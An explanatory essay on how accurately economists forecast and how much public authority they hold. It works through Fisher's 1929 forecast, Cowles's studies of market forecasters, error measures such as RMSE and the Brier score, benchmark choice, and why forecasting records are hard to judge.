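# Economists' forecasting record and their public authority

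## What do economists predict, and what public authority do they have?

Economists forecast quantities such as output, prices and employment. Governments use these forecasts to draw up budgets, central banks to set interest rates, and firms to decide how much to invest and whom to hire. Economists also advise on policy, and the press quotes them as experts. Their forecasts have often been wrong when accuracy mattered most. Forecasters as a group missed the financial crisis of 2008, most recessions, and the inflation of 2021 to 2023. How much these misses should reduce economists' authority depends on what they were predicting and what that authority is based on.

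The most famous failed forecast dates from October 1929, when Irving Fisher, a Yale economist whose weekly business column ran in leading newspapers, announced that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". *The Worst Stock Tip in History* (Latson, 2014) traces the remark to the *New York Times*. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, had peaked at 381 that September. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, it fell by nearly 13 percent on 28 October and nearly 12 percent the next day, and by the summer of 1932 it was 89 percent below its peak. Fisher lost more than the ten million dollars he had made in the boom.

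People remember the remark because it was so wrong, which makes it a poor sample of Fisher's forecasts, let alone of economists' forecasts in general. Fisher's contemporary Roger Babson did predict the crash of 1929, but he had also predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928, and he later predicted a recovery in 1930.

A wrong forecast can also be a reasonable one. Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, asked whether Fisher could have done better with the data he had. They estimated how his indices of share and commodity prices had moved with industrial production up to June 1929, and used the results to project production over the next two years. They then repeated this from later dates, adding the newer data each time. The projections from the summer and early autumn of 1929 showed growth of more than 10 percent a year, and even those from after the crash showed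 some growth. Data from Fisher's rival, the Harvard Economic Service, produced one gloomy projection, in July 1929, of industrial production falling almost 15 percent over two years. It came from a dip in Harvard's "speculation" index that does not appear in other share indices, and by October the projection had turned optimistic. These results do not clear Fisher entirely, because the equations contained only a handful of variables and relied mostly on data from years of growth. A wider search might have found signs of trouble.

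Fisher's later writing is arguably more damaging, because two years of errors in one direction are better evidence about a forecaster than one unlucky sentence. In May 1930 he described the current recession as a thunder-shower compared with the tornado of 1920–21, and in October 1931 he was still reporting improvement.

Share prices are a poor test of economists' forecasting, because investors trade on whatever they can foresee and today's price already reflects it. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, report that a panel of leading American economists agreed unanimously that share prices are hard to predict. Economists also disagree about whether shares were too expensive in 1929. McGrattan and Prescott conclude that they were undervalued even at the peak, which would support Fisher's view of what shares were worth, but not his claim about where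 prices would stay.

### Four kinds of prediction

The public hears at least four different products as "economists' predictions".

A plain forecast states what will happen, as when a bank's chief economist writes in December that the economy will grow by 2 percent next year. Its horizon is the time between making the forecast and the period it refers to. In principle, it is simple to check a forecast by subtracting it from the outturn, which is the value the quantity actually took, as later measured. The difference is the forecast error. If growth comes in at 1.5 percent, the error is minus 0.5 percentage points, and the negative sign means the forecast was too high.

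A conditional forecast takes some inputs as given. For example, a forecaster might say that house prices will rise by 3 percent next year if mortgage rates stay where they are. Central banks often project inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. Official budget forecasts usually assume that the government will carry out the policies it has announced, whether or not the forecasters believe it will. When the assumption turns out to be wrong, the resulting error may not be evidence of how well the forecaster understands the economy. News reports tend to leave out the condition, so readers take the forecast as unconditional.

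Policy predictions are about how outcomes under a policy differ from what would have happened without it. A familiar example is the prediction that a higher cigarette tax will reduce smoking. Sapienza and Zingales used a harder example, the claim that the American stimulus act of 2009 left unemployment lower at the end of 2010 than it would otherwise have been. Unemployment was higher at the end of 2010 than when the act passed, but that does not refute the claim, because it might have been even higher without the act. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the act, so economists have to estimate it, and much of their research is about finding good ways to make such estimates.

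Finally, economists give undated warnings of vulnerability. An economist might say that households have borrowed so heavily against their homes that a fall in house prices would ruin many of them, without predicting when prices will fall. The Harvard service issued such a warning in April 1929, writing that tight credit might well lead to "a renewed unsettlement of stock prices, perhaps a protracted liquidation". The same letter reassured subscribers that business was not in the strained condition that had led to past depressions, so later readers can find either foresight or complacency in it. An undated warning can never be conclusively proved wrong, because the trouble may still come. To judge one, a reader has to ask whether it identified the right weakness and how many similar warnings came to nothing.

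### What forecasters forecast, and how

Most published forecasts concern a few headline quantities. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a period. Forecasters usually predict its real growth, meaning growth after removing the effect of rising prices. Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise, typically measured as the change over twelve months in the cost of a basket of things households buy. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who are working or looking for work) that has no job, so it doesn't count people who have stopped looking.

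"Recession" has two common definitions. Much of the press uses a rule of thumb, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, sets the accepted dates. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs employment, incomes and production alongside GDP. The two definitions conflicted in 2022, when early figures showed American GDP falling in both of the first two quarters, but employers kept hiring and the committee declared no recession. Whether a forecaster who had predicted a recession for that half-year was right depends on the definition.

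The two forecasting services of 1929 used different methods. Harvard's, which businesses could buy from 1919 for $100 a year, looked for patterns in three curves, which plotted speculation, business and money. Harvard took a fall in the speculation curve as a sign that business would decline six to twelve months later. The curves tracked the years 1904 to 1913 impressively, but as Fair and colleagues point out, Harvard had constructed them using those same years. Fisher reasoned from a theory of how money and prices affect trade.

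Modern forecasters combine patterns, theory and much judgement. They begin by estimating the current state of the economy, because official statistics arrive weeks or months late. They then make assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates and policy, and run one or more models. Finally, they adjust the results for whatever they think the models leave out, such as a strike or a new tariff.

Central banks forecast the economy to guide their decisions on interest rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in difficulty, publishes forecasts for most of the world each April and October, with updates in between. Finance ministries need forecasts of tax revenue, which some countries assign to an independent body, such as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. Commercial banks and consultancies forecast for their clients.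 Academic economists seldom publish regular forecasts and more often study the effects of policies. The public therefore uses the word "economists" both for people who fail to predict a recession and for those who estimate how a minimum wage affects employment, though they are often different people.

Several organisations collect forecasts from many sources. A consensus forecast is the average of the forecasts that a panel of professional forecasters gives on the same date. Despite the name, the panel does not confer, and its members may disagree widely. For research, the most useful collection is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly American survey begun in 1968 and now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The bank sends the questionnaire just after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, so that all panellists have the same official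 figures. They give point forecasts (single numbers) for the current quarter and the following four, as well as probabilities, such as the chance that inflation will fall within each of several ranges. The bank publishes averages, medians and individual answers, identifying forecasters by code number instead of name. This lets forecasters be candid and still allows researchers to follow one person's forecasts over the years.

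### Three kinds of authority

Some economists hold power delegated to them by law. The committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can act without persuading anyone outside it. Congress gave it the task of pursuing stable prices and maximum employment, and can change or withdraw that task.

Economic advisers can influence policy but cannot set it. The Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946, can tell an American president that a tariff will raise prices, and the president can impose the tariff anyway. Their influence depends heavily on whom they advise. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, has complained that Presidents Biden and Trump both rejected a technocratic approach that takes trade-offs seriously.

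The public defers to economists more loosely still, by believing something or supporting a policy because economists say so. Surveys can measure this deference in several ways, and the results are not all consistent.

Sapienza and Zingales put 19 statements about economic policy to the University of Chicago's panel of 41 economists and to representative samples of about a thousand American households. On average, the share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups. Politics explained little of this gap. It shrank only to 30 points when they compared the economists with just the Democrats who had a fair amount of trust in markets, a group whose general attitudes resembled the panel's. The gap tended to be widest on the statements where the economists agreed most.

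For three of the statements, the researchers told a separate sample what "nearly all economic experts" thought before asking the question. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each of the selected statements.

| Statement | Economists | Public | Public, told the experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon or petrol tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93 | 23 | 26 |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement left citizens better off on average | 95 | 46 | 51 |
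| Share prices are hard to predict | 100 | 55 | 42 |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92 | 46 | not asked |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 53 | 43 | not asked |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 51 | 56 | not asked |

Learning the experts' view barely changed people's opinions on taxes and trade, and on share prices it moved them away from that view. This is weak evidence, because the study tested only three statements and gave people one sentence of information. A fuller explanation might have persuaded more of them. Still, the follow-up questions suggest that distrust of the government was a bigger obstacle than doubt about economists' competence. The economists had apparently assumed that other tax cuts would offset the petrol tax. When the researchers asked people who preferred car standards whether they would switch to the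 tax if the government promised such cuts, only 17 percent said yes. Of those who refused, 51 percent said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14 percent said they did not trust experts.

About a decade later, the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with ten newer statements and found an average gap of 25 points. This cannot show that the gap has narrowed, because the survey used different questions and included only 100 members of the public. The gap varied widely between statements. Among those with an opinion, 7 percent of the economists and 80 percent of the public favoured a law against "price gouging", or excessive pricing during a market shock, while nearly everyone in both groups wanted governments to secure supplies of semiconductors.

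In the most recent survey of trust in economists, *The Remain/Leave divide in trust levels is still present*, YouGov found in 2026 that 37 percent of Britons trust economists when they talk about their own field, and 34 percent do not. Weather forecasters scored 62 percent, doctors 83 percent and politicians 4 percent. The survey marked ten years since the minister Michael Gove, campaigning for Britain to leave the European Union, said that people had "had enough of experts". He was explicitly criticising their record, and described organisations "saying that they know what is best and getting it consistently wrong". Yet trust in economists has risen from 25 percent in 2017, even though economists failed to predict the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Two surveys nine years apart cannot explain the rise, and trust in weather forecasters grew almost as much, but public trust evidently does not fall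 after every large forecasting failure. It is more closely related to politics, with 48 percent of those who voted to remain in the European Union trusting economists, against 26 percent of those who voted to leave.

People can also trust economists less than most other scientists yet be willing to give them about as much influence. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* reports a survey in which 2,780 Americans recruited online each rated four scientific occupations. Economists ranked second to last on trust, ahead of only political scientists, with a score of 4.28 on a scale of 1 to 7. Respondents then imagined facing an urgent national problem and divided 100 points of influence among scientists of a given type, politicians, citizens, their own family and others. Economists received 24.1 points, close to the average of 25.5 for all the scientists. Perceived morality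 predicted trust much more strongly than perceived competence did, and only political scientists scored lower than economists on morality. A better forecasting record might therefore improve economists' reputation less than they would hope.

Public trust, then, is a poor guide to how much authority economists have earned, and the forecasting record has to be weighed separately for each kind of authority. Even if all of it ultimately depends on successful prediction, as some critics hold, different kinds depend on different predictions. A central bank's forecasts are relevant to whether it should have delegated power, because changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, but so is whether elected politicians would set rates any better. A minister considering a carbon tax needs an adviser who can estimate its effects on emissions and household budgets, and a string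 of missed recessions is only indirect evidence about that ability. An economist who names the month of the next downturn on television is asking for deference on the basis of forecasts with specific dates, and that claim should be judged by the record of such forecasts.

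## How is a forecast scored, and what counts as skill?

A forecast can be accurate without showing skill. Anyone can predict that shops will sell more in December than in November and be right nearly every year. A forecaster shows skill by doing better than a benchmark, which is a simple rule or rival forecast that people could have used instead.

One of the first large tests of this kind concerned share prices. Alfred Cowles's *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933) examined 45 professional agencies that picked shares or forecast the whole market, mostly between January 1928 and June 1932. Cowles, an American businessman who founded an institute for economic research, hoped to find agencies that could forecast successfully, because their methods might point to economic theories "whose soundness had been established by successful prediction" (quoted on the blog The Irrelevant Investor).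 He found none. As a group, the 24 publications that forecast the market did 4 percent a year worse than the average of purely random forecasts, and even the best did little, if any, better than chance would explain (conclusions reprinted in Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*).

The follow-up study, *Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles 1944), tracked 11 of the forecasters for between 10 and 15½ years and turned their loosely worded advice into scores. Two readers independently graded how bullish each forecast was. Cowles then calculated the returns of an investor who put everything into shares when the forecaster was fully bullish, half when the forecaster was doubtful, and nothing when the forecaster was fully bearish. His benchmark was an investor who always kept half their money in shares, which gives the average result of all possible forecasts. If shares rose by 20 percent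 in a week, the follower of a fully bullish forecaster would have $1.20 for every dollar and the benchmark investor would have $1.10, so the forecaster would be 9 percent ahead.

On average, the 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by 0.2 percent a year. The best beat it by 6 percent, and the worst fell behind it by almost as much. Cowles warned against making much of the best result, because the best of 11 people guessing at random might also do well. Cowles then traced the winning agency's forecasts back to 1903 and found that following them for 40 years would have earned 14.2 percent a year, against 10.9 percent from holding the shares in the Dow Jones index throughout. That was probably not all luck. But the agency had always tried to follow the trend, and a mechanical rule of expecting prices to keep moving in the same direction might have done much the same, since between 1836 and 1935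 share prices moved in the same direction as in the month before about 62 percent of the time.

### Measuring the size of errors

Henri Theil, a Dutch economist who pioneered the evaluation of economic forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, compared them with the simple rule of predicting no change. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used a more demanding benchmark that extrapolates from past values of the variable being forecast. They reasoned that extrapolation is quick and cheap, so a forecaster who charges more should produce smaller errors.

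There are two common ways to summarise a set of errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is their average size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. For n forecasts with errors e₁, e₂, … eₙ:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

Both measures are in the same units as the forecast, such as percentage points of growth. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so an error of 2 points counts four times as much as an error of 1 point. Most evaluations of economic forecasts use the RMSE, which makes sense if one large miss does more harm than several small ones.

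To compare a forecaster with a benchmark over the same period, divide one RMSE by the other:

Relative RMSE = benchmark's RMSE ÷ forecaster's RMSE

A value above 1 favours the forecaster. (Theil's index and that of Mincer and Zarnowitz are the other way up, so values below 1 favour the forecaster.)

Suppose an economist forecasts growth for four years, one of which turns out to be a recession. The benchmark is a naive rule that predicts 2 percent every year.

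| Year | Outturn | Economist's forecast | Economist's error | Rule's forecast | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The economist's squared errors add up to 7, which gives an RMSE of √(7 ÷ 4) = 1.32. The rule's add up to 9.25, which gives 1.52. The economist is more accurate overall, with a relative RMSE (the rule's divided by the economist's) of 1.15. That advantage comes entirely from year 3, when the economist did not predict the recession but forecast 1.5 percent, while the rule forecast 2. Without that year, the rule is more accurate, with an RMSE of 0.29 compared with the economist's 0.50.

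The ranking also depends on the choice of measure. Over all four years, the economist's MAE is 1.00 and the rule's is 0.88, so the rule is more accurate by this measure even with the recession included. MAE weighs every tenth of a point equally, so someone who mainly fears large misses should still prefer the economist.

Forecasts of two quantities can be equally accurate but differ greatly in skill. Mincer and Zarnowitz evaluated one set of American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963 whose RMSE was just under 2 percent of the average actual value for both national output and household consumption. But consumption grew so steadily that extrapolation predicted it almost as well as the forecasters did, and the forecasters' relative RMSE was only 1.08. For output, which was harder to extrapolate, it was 1.74.

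### Finding patterns in the errors

The RMSE measures the size of errors but cannot reveal whether they follow a pattern that the forecaster could have corrected. The simplest pattern is bias, a tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low on average. Economists test for it with a very simple regression, a method that fits an equation to data:

eₜ = β + uₜ

Here eₜ is the error in period t, β is the average error, and uₜ is the remainder. The error is the outturn minus the forecast, so a positive β means the forecasts were too low on average. The test divides the estimate of β by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. In large samples, a result above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

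In the four-year example, the average error is −0.5, so the economist was on average half a point too optimistic. The standard error is 0.71, which gives a test result of −0.7, far too small to establish a bias. The optimism comes entirely from the recession year, and in the other three years the forecasts were slightly too low.

An unbiased forecaster can still be a bad one. Someone who is 3 points too high one year and 3 points too low the next has no bias at all. The mean squared error (the RMSE before taking the square root) splits exactly into two parts:

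mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. For the economist, 1.75 = 0.25 + 1.50, so eliminating the bias would have reduced the total by only a seventh.

Mincer and Zarnowitz designed a regression that looks for bias and a second fault together:

outturn = a + b × forecast + u

If the forecasts need no correction, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the forecaster exaggerates and could do better by moving unusually high and low forecasts closer to the average. If b is above 1, those forecasts are already too close to the average. Most of the business forecasts in the study failed the joint test of a = 0 and b = 1, mainly because of bias. One set of forecasts put American national output at an average of $447 billion a year, when the actual average was $458 billion.

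Even the best forecasts should vary less than the economy does, because nobody can foresee every shock. When errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the variance of the outturns equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. A run of cautious-looking forecasts therefore does not prove that the forecaster was too timid.

Efficiency is a more demanding standard. A forecast is efficient if the forecaster used all the information available when making it, so that nothing known at the time could have predicted the error. Researchers cannot test the full standard because they cannot list everything a forecaster might have known. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) therefore tested a weaker version that uses only the forecaster's own earlier forecasts.

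The test follows successive forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's growth at 2.4 percent in January, 2.1 in April, 1.8 in July and 1.5 in October. Each revision is −0.3, and anyone watching might guess that the next will be negative too. If the forecaster could also have guessed this, the January forecast should already have been lower. In an efficient series, each revision reflects only fresh news, so earlier revisions do not help to predict it. If r₁ is the latest revision, r₂ the one before, and so on, the regression is:

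r₁ = a + b₂r₂ + b₃r₃ + … + u

Efficiency requires all the b coefficients to be zero. Positive ones suggest that the forecaster absorbs news gradually instead of all at once. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, Nordhaus found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

A related test asks whether revisions predict the errors that remain after them. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, who evaluate forecasts at the Bank of England, use this equation:

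error = a + b × revision + u

Suppose a forecaster raises an inflation forecast by 1 point and it is still half a point too low. If this happens regularly, b is positive and the forecaster is underreacting to news. A negative b means the forecaster is overreacting, with revisions that tend to go too far.

These tests use hindsight, which weakens what they can show about forecasters. A researcher with 40 years of data can find a pattern that nobody could have recognised after the first 20. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that an equation can show that forecasters ignored information only if it predicts errors in years not used to estimate it. Many published equations do badly at this and would not have helped forecasters at the time. There are exceptions, notably a steady bias in interest rate forecasts.

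### Could the winner just be lucky?

Even when two forecasters are equally good, one will almost always have a lower RMSE than the other. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines comparing two sets of inflation forecasts, one from the SPF and one inferred from bond prices. The survey's mean squared error is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92. This difference alone doesn't show that the survey is the better forecaster, because it may only have been lucky in those years.

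Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, provided what became the standard test. For each period, it subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's:

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

It then divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = average of dₜ ÷ standard error of that average

If the two forecasters are equally accurate, DM will be between about −2 and 2 in roughly 95 percent of large samples. In the four-year example, the differences (the economist's squared error minus the rule's) are 0.25, 0, −2.75 and 0.25. Their average is −0.56 and the standard error is 0.73, so DM is about −0.8. This is within that range, so the economist's lower average squared error could easily be luck.

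*Econometrica*, the journal that had published Cowles in its first year, rejected the paper. Diebold recalls that the referee wrote a quarter of a page, bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. By 2012 the paper had over 3,000 citations, partly because the test is easy to use. It requires only the forecast errors, so researchers can apply it to a forecast from someone's intuition or a secret commercial model. The test also works with measures other than squared error, so a central bank that worries more about underestimating inflation than overestimating it can penalise underestimates more heavily.

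The test assumes that the gap in accuracy between the two forecasters is stable over time, apart from random variation. This is doubtful if one of them does better only in crises. Abiry and colleagues warn that such instability can hide a large difference in accuracy, so a DM close to zero does not prove that two forecasters are equally good.

Long-horizon forecasts are harder to score because their errors overlap. When forecasters predict two years ahead every quarter, a single oil shock can spoil eight forecasts in a row, and those eight errors contain much less information than eight independent ones would. The standard error has to allow for this overlap. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) found that in small samples the usual correction frequently produces a negative estimate of the variance,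 which cannot be negative.

### Scoring probabilities

If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of recession, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong. Such forecasts can be usefully judged only as a series, on two separate qualities.

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of recession, a recession follows about 30 percent of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities before events that happen than before those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. If recessions occur in one year out of ten, someone who says "10 percent" every year is well calibrated but does not distinguish recession years from the rest. A forecaster who says 60 percent before every recession and 50 percent in every other year discriminates perfectly but is poorly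 calibrated, because no recession ever follows the 50 percent forecasts.

To measure discrimination on its own, researchers often pick a probability threshold, such as 20 percent, and count every forecast above it as an alarm. The hit rate is the share of recessions that had an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of other years that had one. Lowering the threshold usually raises both. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many false alarms a user must accept to catch a given share of recessions.

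The Brier score reflects both qualities. Each forecast is a probability x between 0 and 1, and the result y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For n forecasts:

Brier score = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] ÷ n

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain that the Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of recession is 30 percent and says so expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 50 percent would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0 would raise it to 0.30.

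Suppose there is one recession in ten years. An economist put its probability at 30 percent in the year it happened and at 10 percent in each of the other nine. The recession year contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and each of the others contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.58, so the Brier score is 0.058. A benchmark of 10 percent every year scores 0.090. The skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the benchmark's score:

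Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score)

The skill score here is 1 − 0.058 ÷ 0.090 = 0.36. A score of 0 would mean no improvement on the benchmark, 1 would mean a perfect forecast, and a negative score would mean a worse forecast than the benchmark. Counting right and wrong calls would not have shown the improvement, because neither forecaster ever put the probability of recession above 50 percent, so both "missed" the only one.

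Dimitriadis and colleagues split a score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.090 here, which is also the Brier score of the best constant forecast, because that forecast has no miscalibration and no discrimination. The economist has the maximum discrimination of 0.090, because the only recession came in the year given the highest probability, but also has miscalibration of 0.058. With hindsight, the economist should have said 100 percent in that year and 0 in the others, but a single recession is too little evidence to recommend such extreme forecasts. If the recession had come in one of the 10 percent years, the economist's Brier score would have been 0.098 and the skill score −0.09.

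Other proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit. In an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's but an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which can happen only when a forecaster gave zero probability to something that then occurred.

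### Choosing the benchmark

Most arguments about whether economists can forecast are partly about which benchmark to use. The results in the four-year example vary greatly with the benchmark. The table assumes that growth was 2 percent in the year before the first forecast, and adds an invented consensus forecast of 2, 2, 1 and 2 percent.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's RMSE | Economist's relative RMSE |
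|---|---|---|
| No change in growth (same as last year) | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| No change in the level of GDP (zero growth) | 1.95 | 1.48 |
| Autoregression (1 point plus half of last year's growth) | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| 2 percent every year | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| Average of the four outturns | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Consensus forecast | 1.03 | 0.78 |

"No change" can mean two things, as the first two rows illustrate. Predicting the same growth as last year works poorly when growth collapses and quickly recovers, because the rule misses the recession and then predicts another one. A no-change forecast is much harder to beat when the quantity moves slowly, as unemployment often does.

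The long-run average is a harder benchmark to beat for growth, especially at long horizons, where knowledge of the present is less useful. A forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing about the particular year. The average must be calculated from data available when the forecast was made. The average of the four outturns does better than "2 percent every year" only because it already includes the recession.

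An autoregression predicts a quantity from its own recent values. The simplest version is:

next value = a + b × latest value

This is a constant forecast, like the long-run average, when b is 0, and it predicts no change when b is 1 and a is 0. Estimating a and b from past data shows which of the two fits the series better. For a fair comparison, Abiry and colleagues re-estimate their benchmark models for each forecast date, using only the figures published by then. The result still depends on the benchmark. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts eight quarters ahead have a relative RMSE of 1.53 against no change, but only 1.02 against an autoregression.

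The consensus is usually harder to beat than most of the individual forecasts in it, because averaging cancels some of their separate errors. But comparing forecasters with the consensus doesn't show whether they are any good as a group, since they may all miss the same recession. A newspaper should use that comparison to decide which economist to quote, but a finance ministry deciding whether to employ forecasters at all would learn more from comparing them with an autoregression, which one employee could run in an afternoon.

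A benchmark also has to be comparable in every way that matters to the user. Cowles also examined William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, who made 90 predictions of changes in the market over 26 years and got exactly half right. Following his advice would have earned 12 percent a year, against 15.5 percent from holding the Dow Jones shares throughout, so Cowles concluded that Hamilton had failed. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* notes that later researchers found this test flawed because it compared returns without adjusting for risk. An investor who sometimes sells and holds cash will usually earn less in a long boom, but also has less to lose in a crash.

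## Why is a forecasting record hard to judge fairly?

Scoring works best when there are many forecasts, the quantity being forecast is well measured, and all the forecasters were trying to be as accurate as possible. Real records rarely meet these conditions, which can make forecasters look better or worse than they are.

### Forecasts that depend on assumptions

In February 2021 the Bank of England forecast high unemployment in Britain. During the pandemic the government had been paying most of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, through its furlough scheme. The Bank bases its forecasts on announced government policy. Ministers had not yet announced an extension of the scheme, so the Bank had to assume it would soon end, although an extension was widely expected. Ministers extended it the following month, and unemployment fell that year.

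*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives two more examples. Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote this review at the Bank's request. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption, which few people believed, that the government would do nothing about households' energy bills. That November it again forecast a long recession, largely because it used financial markets' expectations of interest rates, which were probably higher than its own committee's.

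Bernanke's remedy is to re-run old forecasts using the actual values of the assumed inputs. Suppose a central bank forecast unemployment of 8 percent and the actual rate was 4.5 percent, so the forecast was 3.5 points too high. If the re-run forecast is 5.5 percent, the assumptions account for 2.5 points of the error and the bank's models and judgement for the remaining point.

Comparing a forecast's assumptions with what happened can also rule out an excuse for its failure. By August 2023 the Bank of England had raised its interest rate to 5.25 percent, about as high as the markets had expected the previous November, but the long recession it had forecast still did not come. The interest rate assumption therefore cannot explain that miss. Similarly, unemployment kept falling after the furlough scheme closed in September 2021, so the Bank had probably also overestimated how many furloughed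 workers would lose their jobs.

Outsiders can seldom re-run a forecast because they lack the models, and Bernanke found the Bank's own system too unwieldy to produce many alternative versions. To avoid part of the problem, Coroneo (2025) suggests in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank's staff use the interest rate path their models produce instead of the one markets expect. Readers could then treat the result much more like a plain forecast. Markets have often been poor guides to the Bank's decisions, and in 2010–11 they expected interest rate rises that never happened.

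### Revised data

In April 2012, official figures showed that the British economy had shrunk for two quarters in a row, so anyone who had predicted a recession seemed to have been right. In June 2013, the statistics office revised a small fall in the first quarter of 2012 to zero growth, so the official figures no longer showed a recession.

A data vintage is the version of a statistic published at a given date. The choice of vintage can determine which forecaster looks more accurate. If one economist predicts growth of 1 percent and another predicts 2 percent, the first is closer to an initial estimate of 1.2 percent, but the second is closer to a revised figure of 1.9 percent. Coroneo notes that revisions cause serious difficulties in judging forecasts of GDP growth but matter much less for inflation.

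Later figures are usually more accurate, but they may measure something slightly different. In 2013, for example, American statisticians began counting research spending as investment, which also raised the GDP figures for past years. A forecaster in 1995 was predicting GDP under the old definition. An evaluator should therefore choose which release of the data to use before seeing the scores, and also report scores against a second release if the ranking depends on the choice.

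### Many forecasters, few events

The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the United States had only eight recessions between then and 2023. Surveying more forecasters about each recession adds little information, because they use much the same data and make similar mistakes.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how similar the mistakes are. They estimated the average correlation between SPF forecasters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move in perfect step. It was between 0.80 and 0.84 for growth, depending on the horizon, and between 0.58 and 0.65 for inflation. If ρ is this correlation and k is the number of forecasts in an average, then:

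mean squared error of the average ÷ mean squared error of a single forecast = [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

If forecasters' errors were unrelated, averaging 100 forecasts would cut the mean squared error to a hundredth of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, as for growth forecasts, it falls only to (1 + 99 × 0.8) ÷ 100 = 0.80 of its original size. By this measure, 100 growth forecasters are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. For inflation, with a correlation of 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.7. The growth correlation may be unusually high because the data include 2020, when the pandemic caused enormous errors that everyone shared. But shared shocks also make a crisis hard to use as a test, because a hundred economists all failing to foresee a recession is closer to one miss than to a hundred.

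Adding more countries and decades to a study helps less than it seems to, because large shocks cross borders. Bernanke compared the Bank of England with six other central banks and found that all seven banks' inflation forecast errors jumped in 2021 and 2022. Those errors are therefore far from seven separate tests. Evaluators should base their confidence in a result on the number of events it covers rather than the number of forecasts.

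### Lucky runs and bold calls

Suppose 200 people toss coins to predict whether share prices will rise or fall each year, and both results are equally likely. After five years, about six people (200 ÷ 2⁵ = 6.25) will have been right every time. The chance that at least one will be right seven years running is 79 percent. Anyone who had not heard about the other 199 would mistake that person's luck for exceptional skill.

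The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is to choose the winners first and then score only their later predictions. If luck alone produced the six perfect records, about three of the six will be wrong in the following year. It also helps to know how many contests there were. FocusEconomics' *Top Economists to Follow in 2027* lists 132 economists who together won more than 350 of the company's accuracy awards in a year, including 120 first places. Some of them are probably very good, but so many prizes would produce plenty of winners even if everyone were equally skilled.

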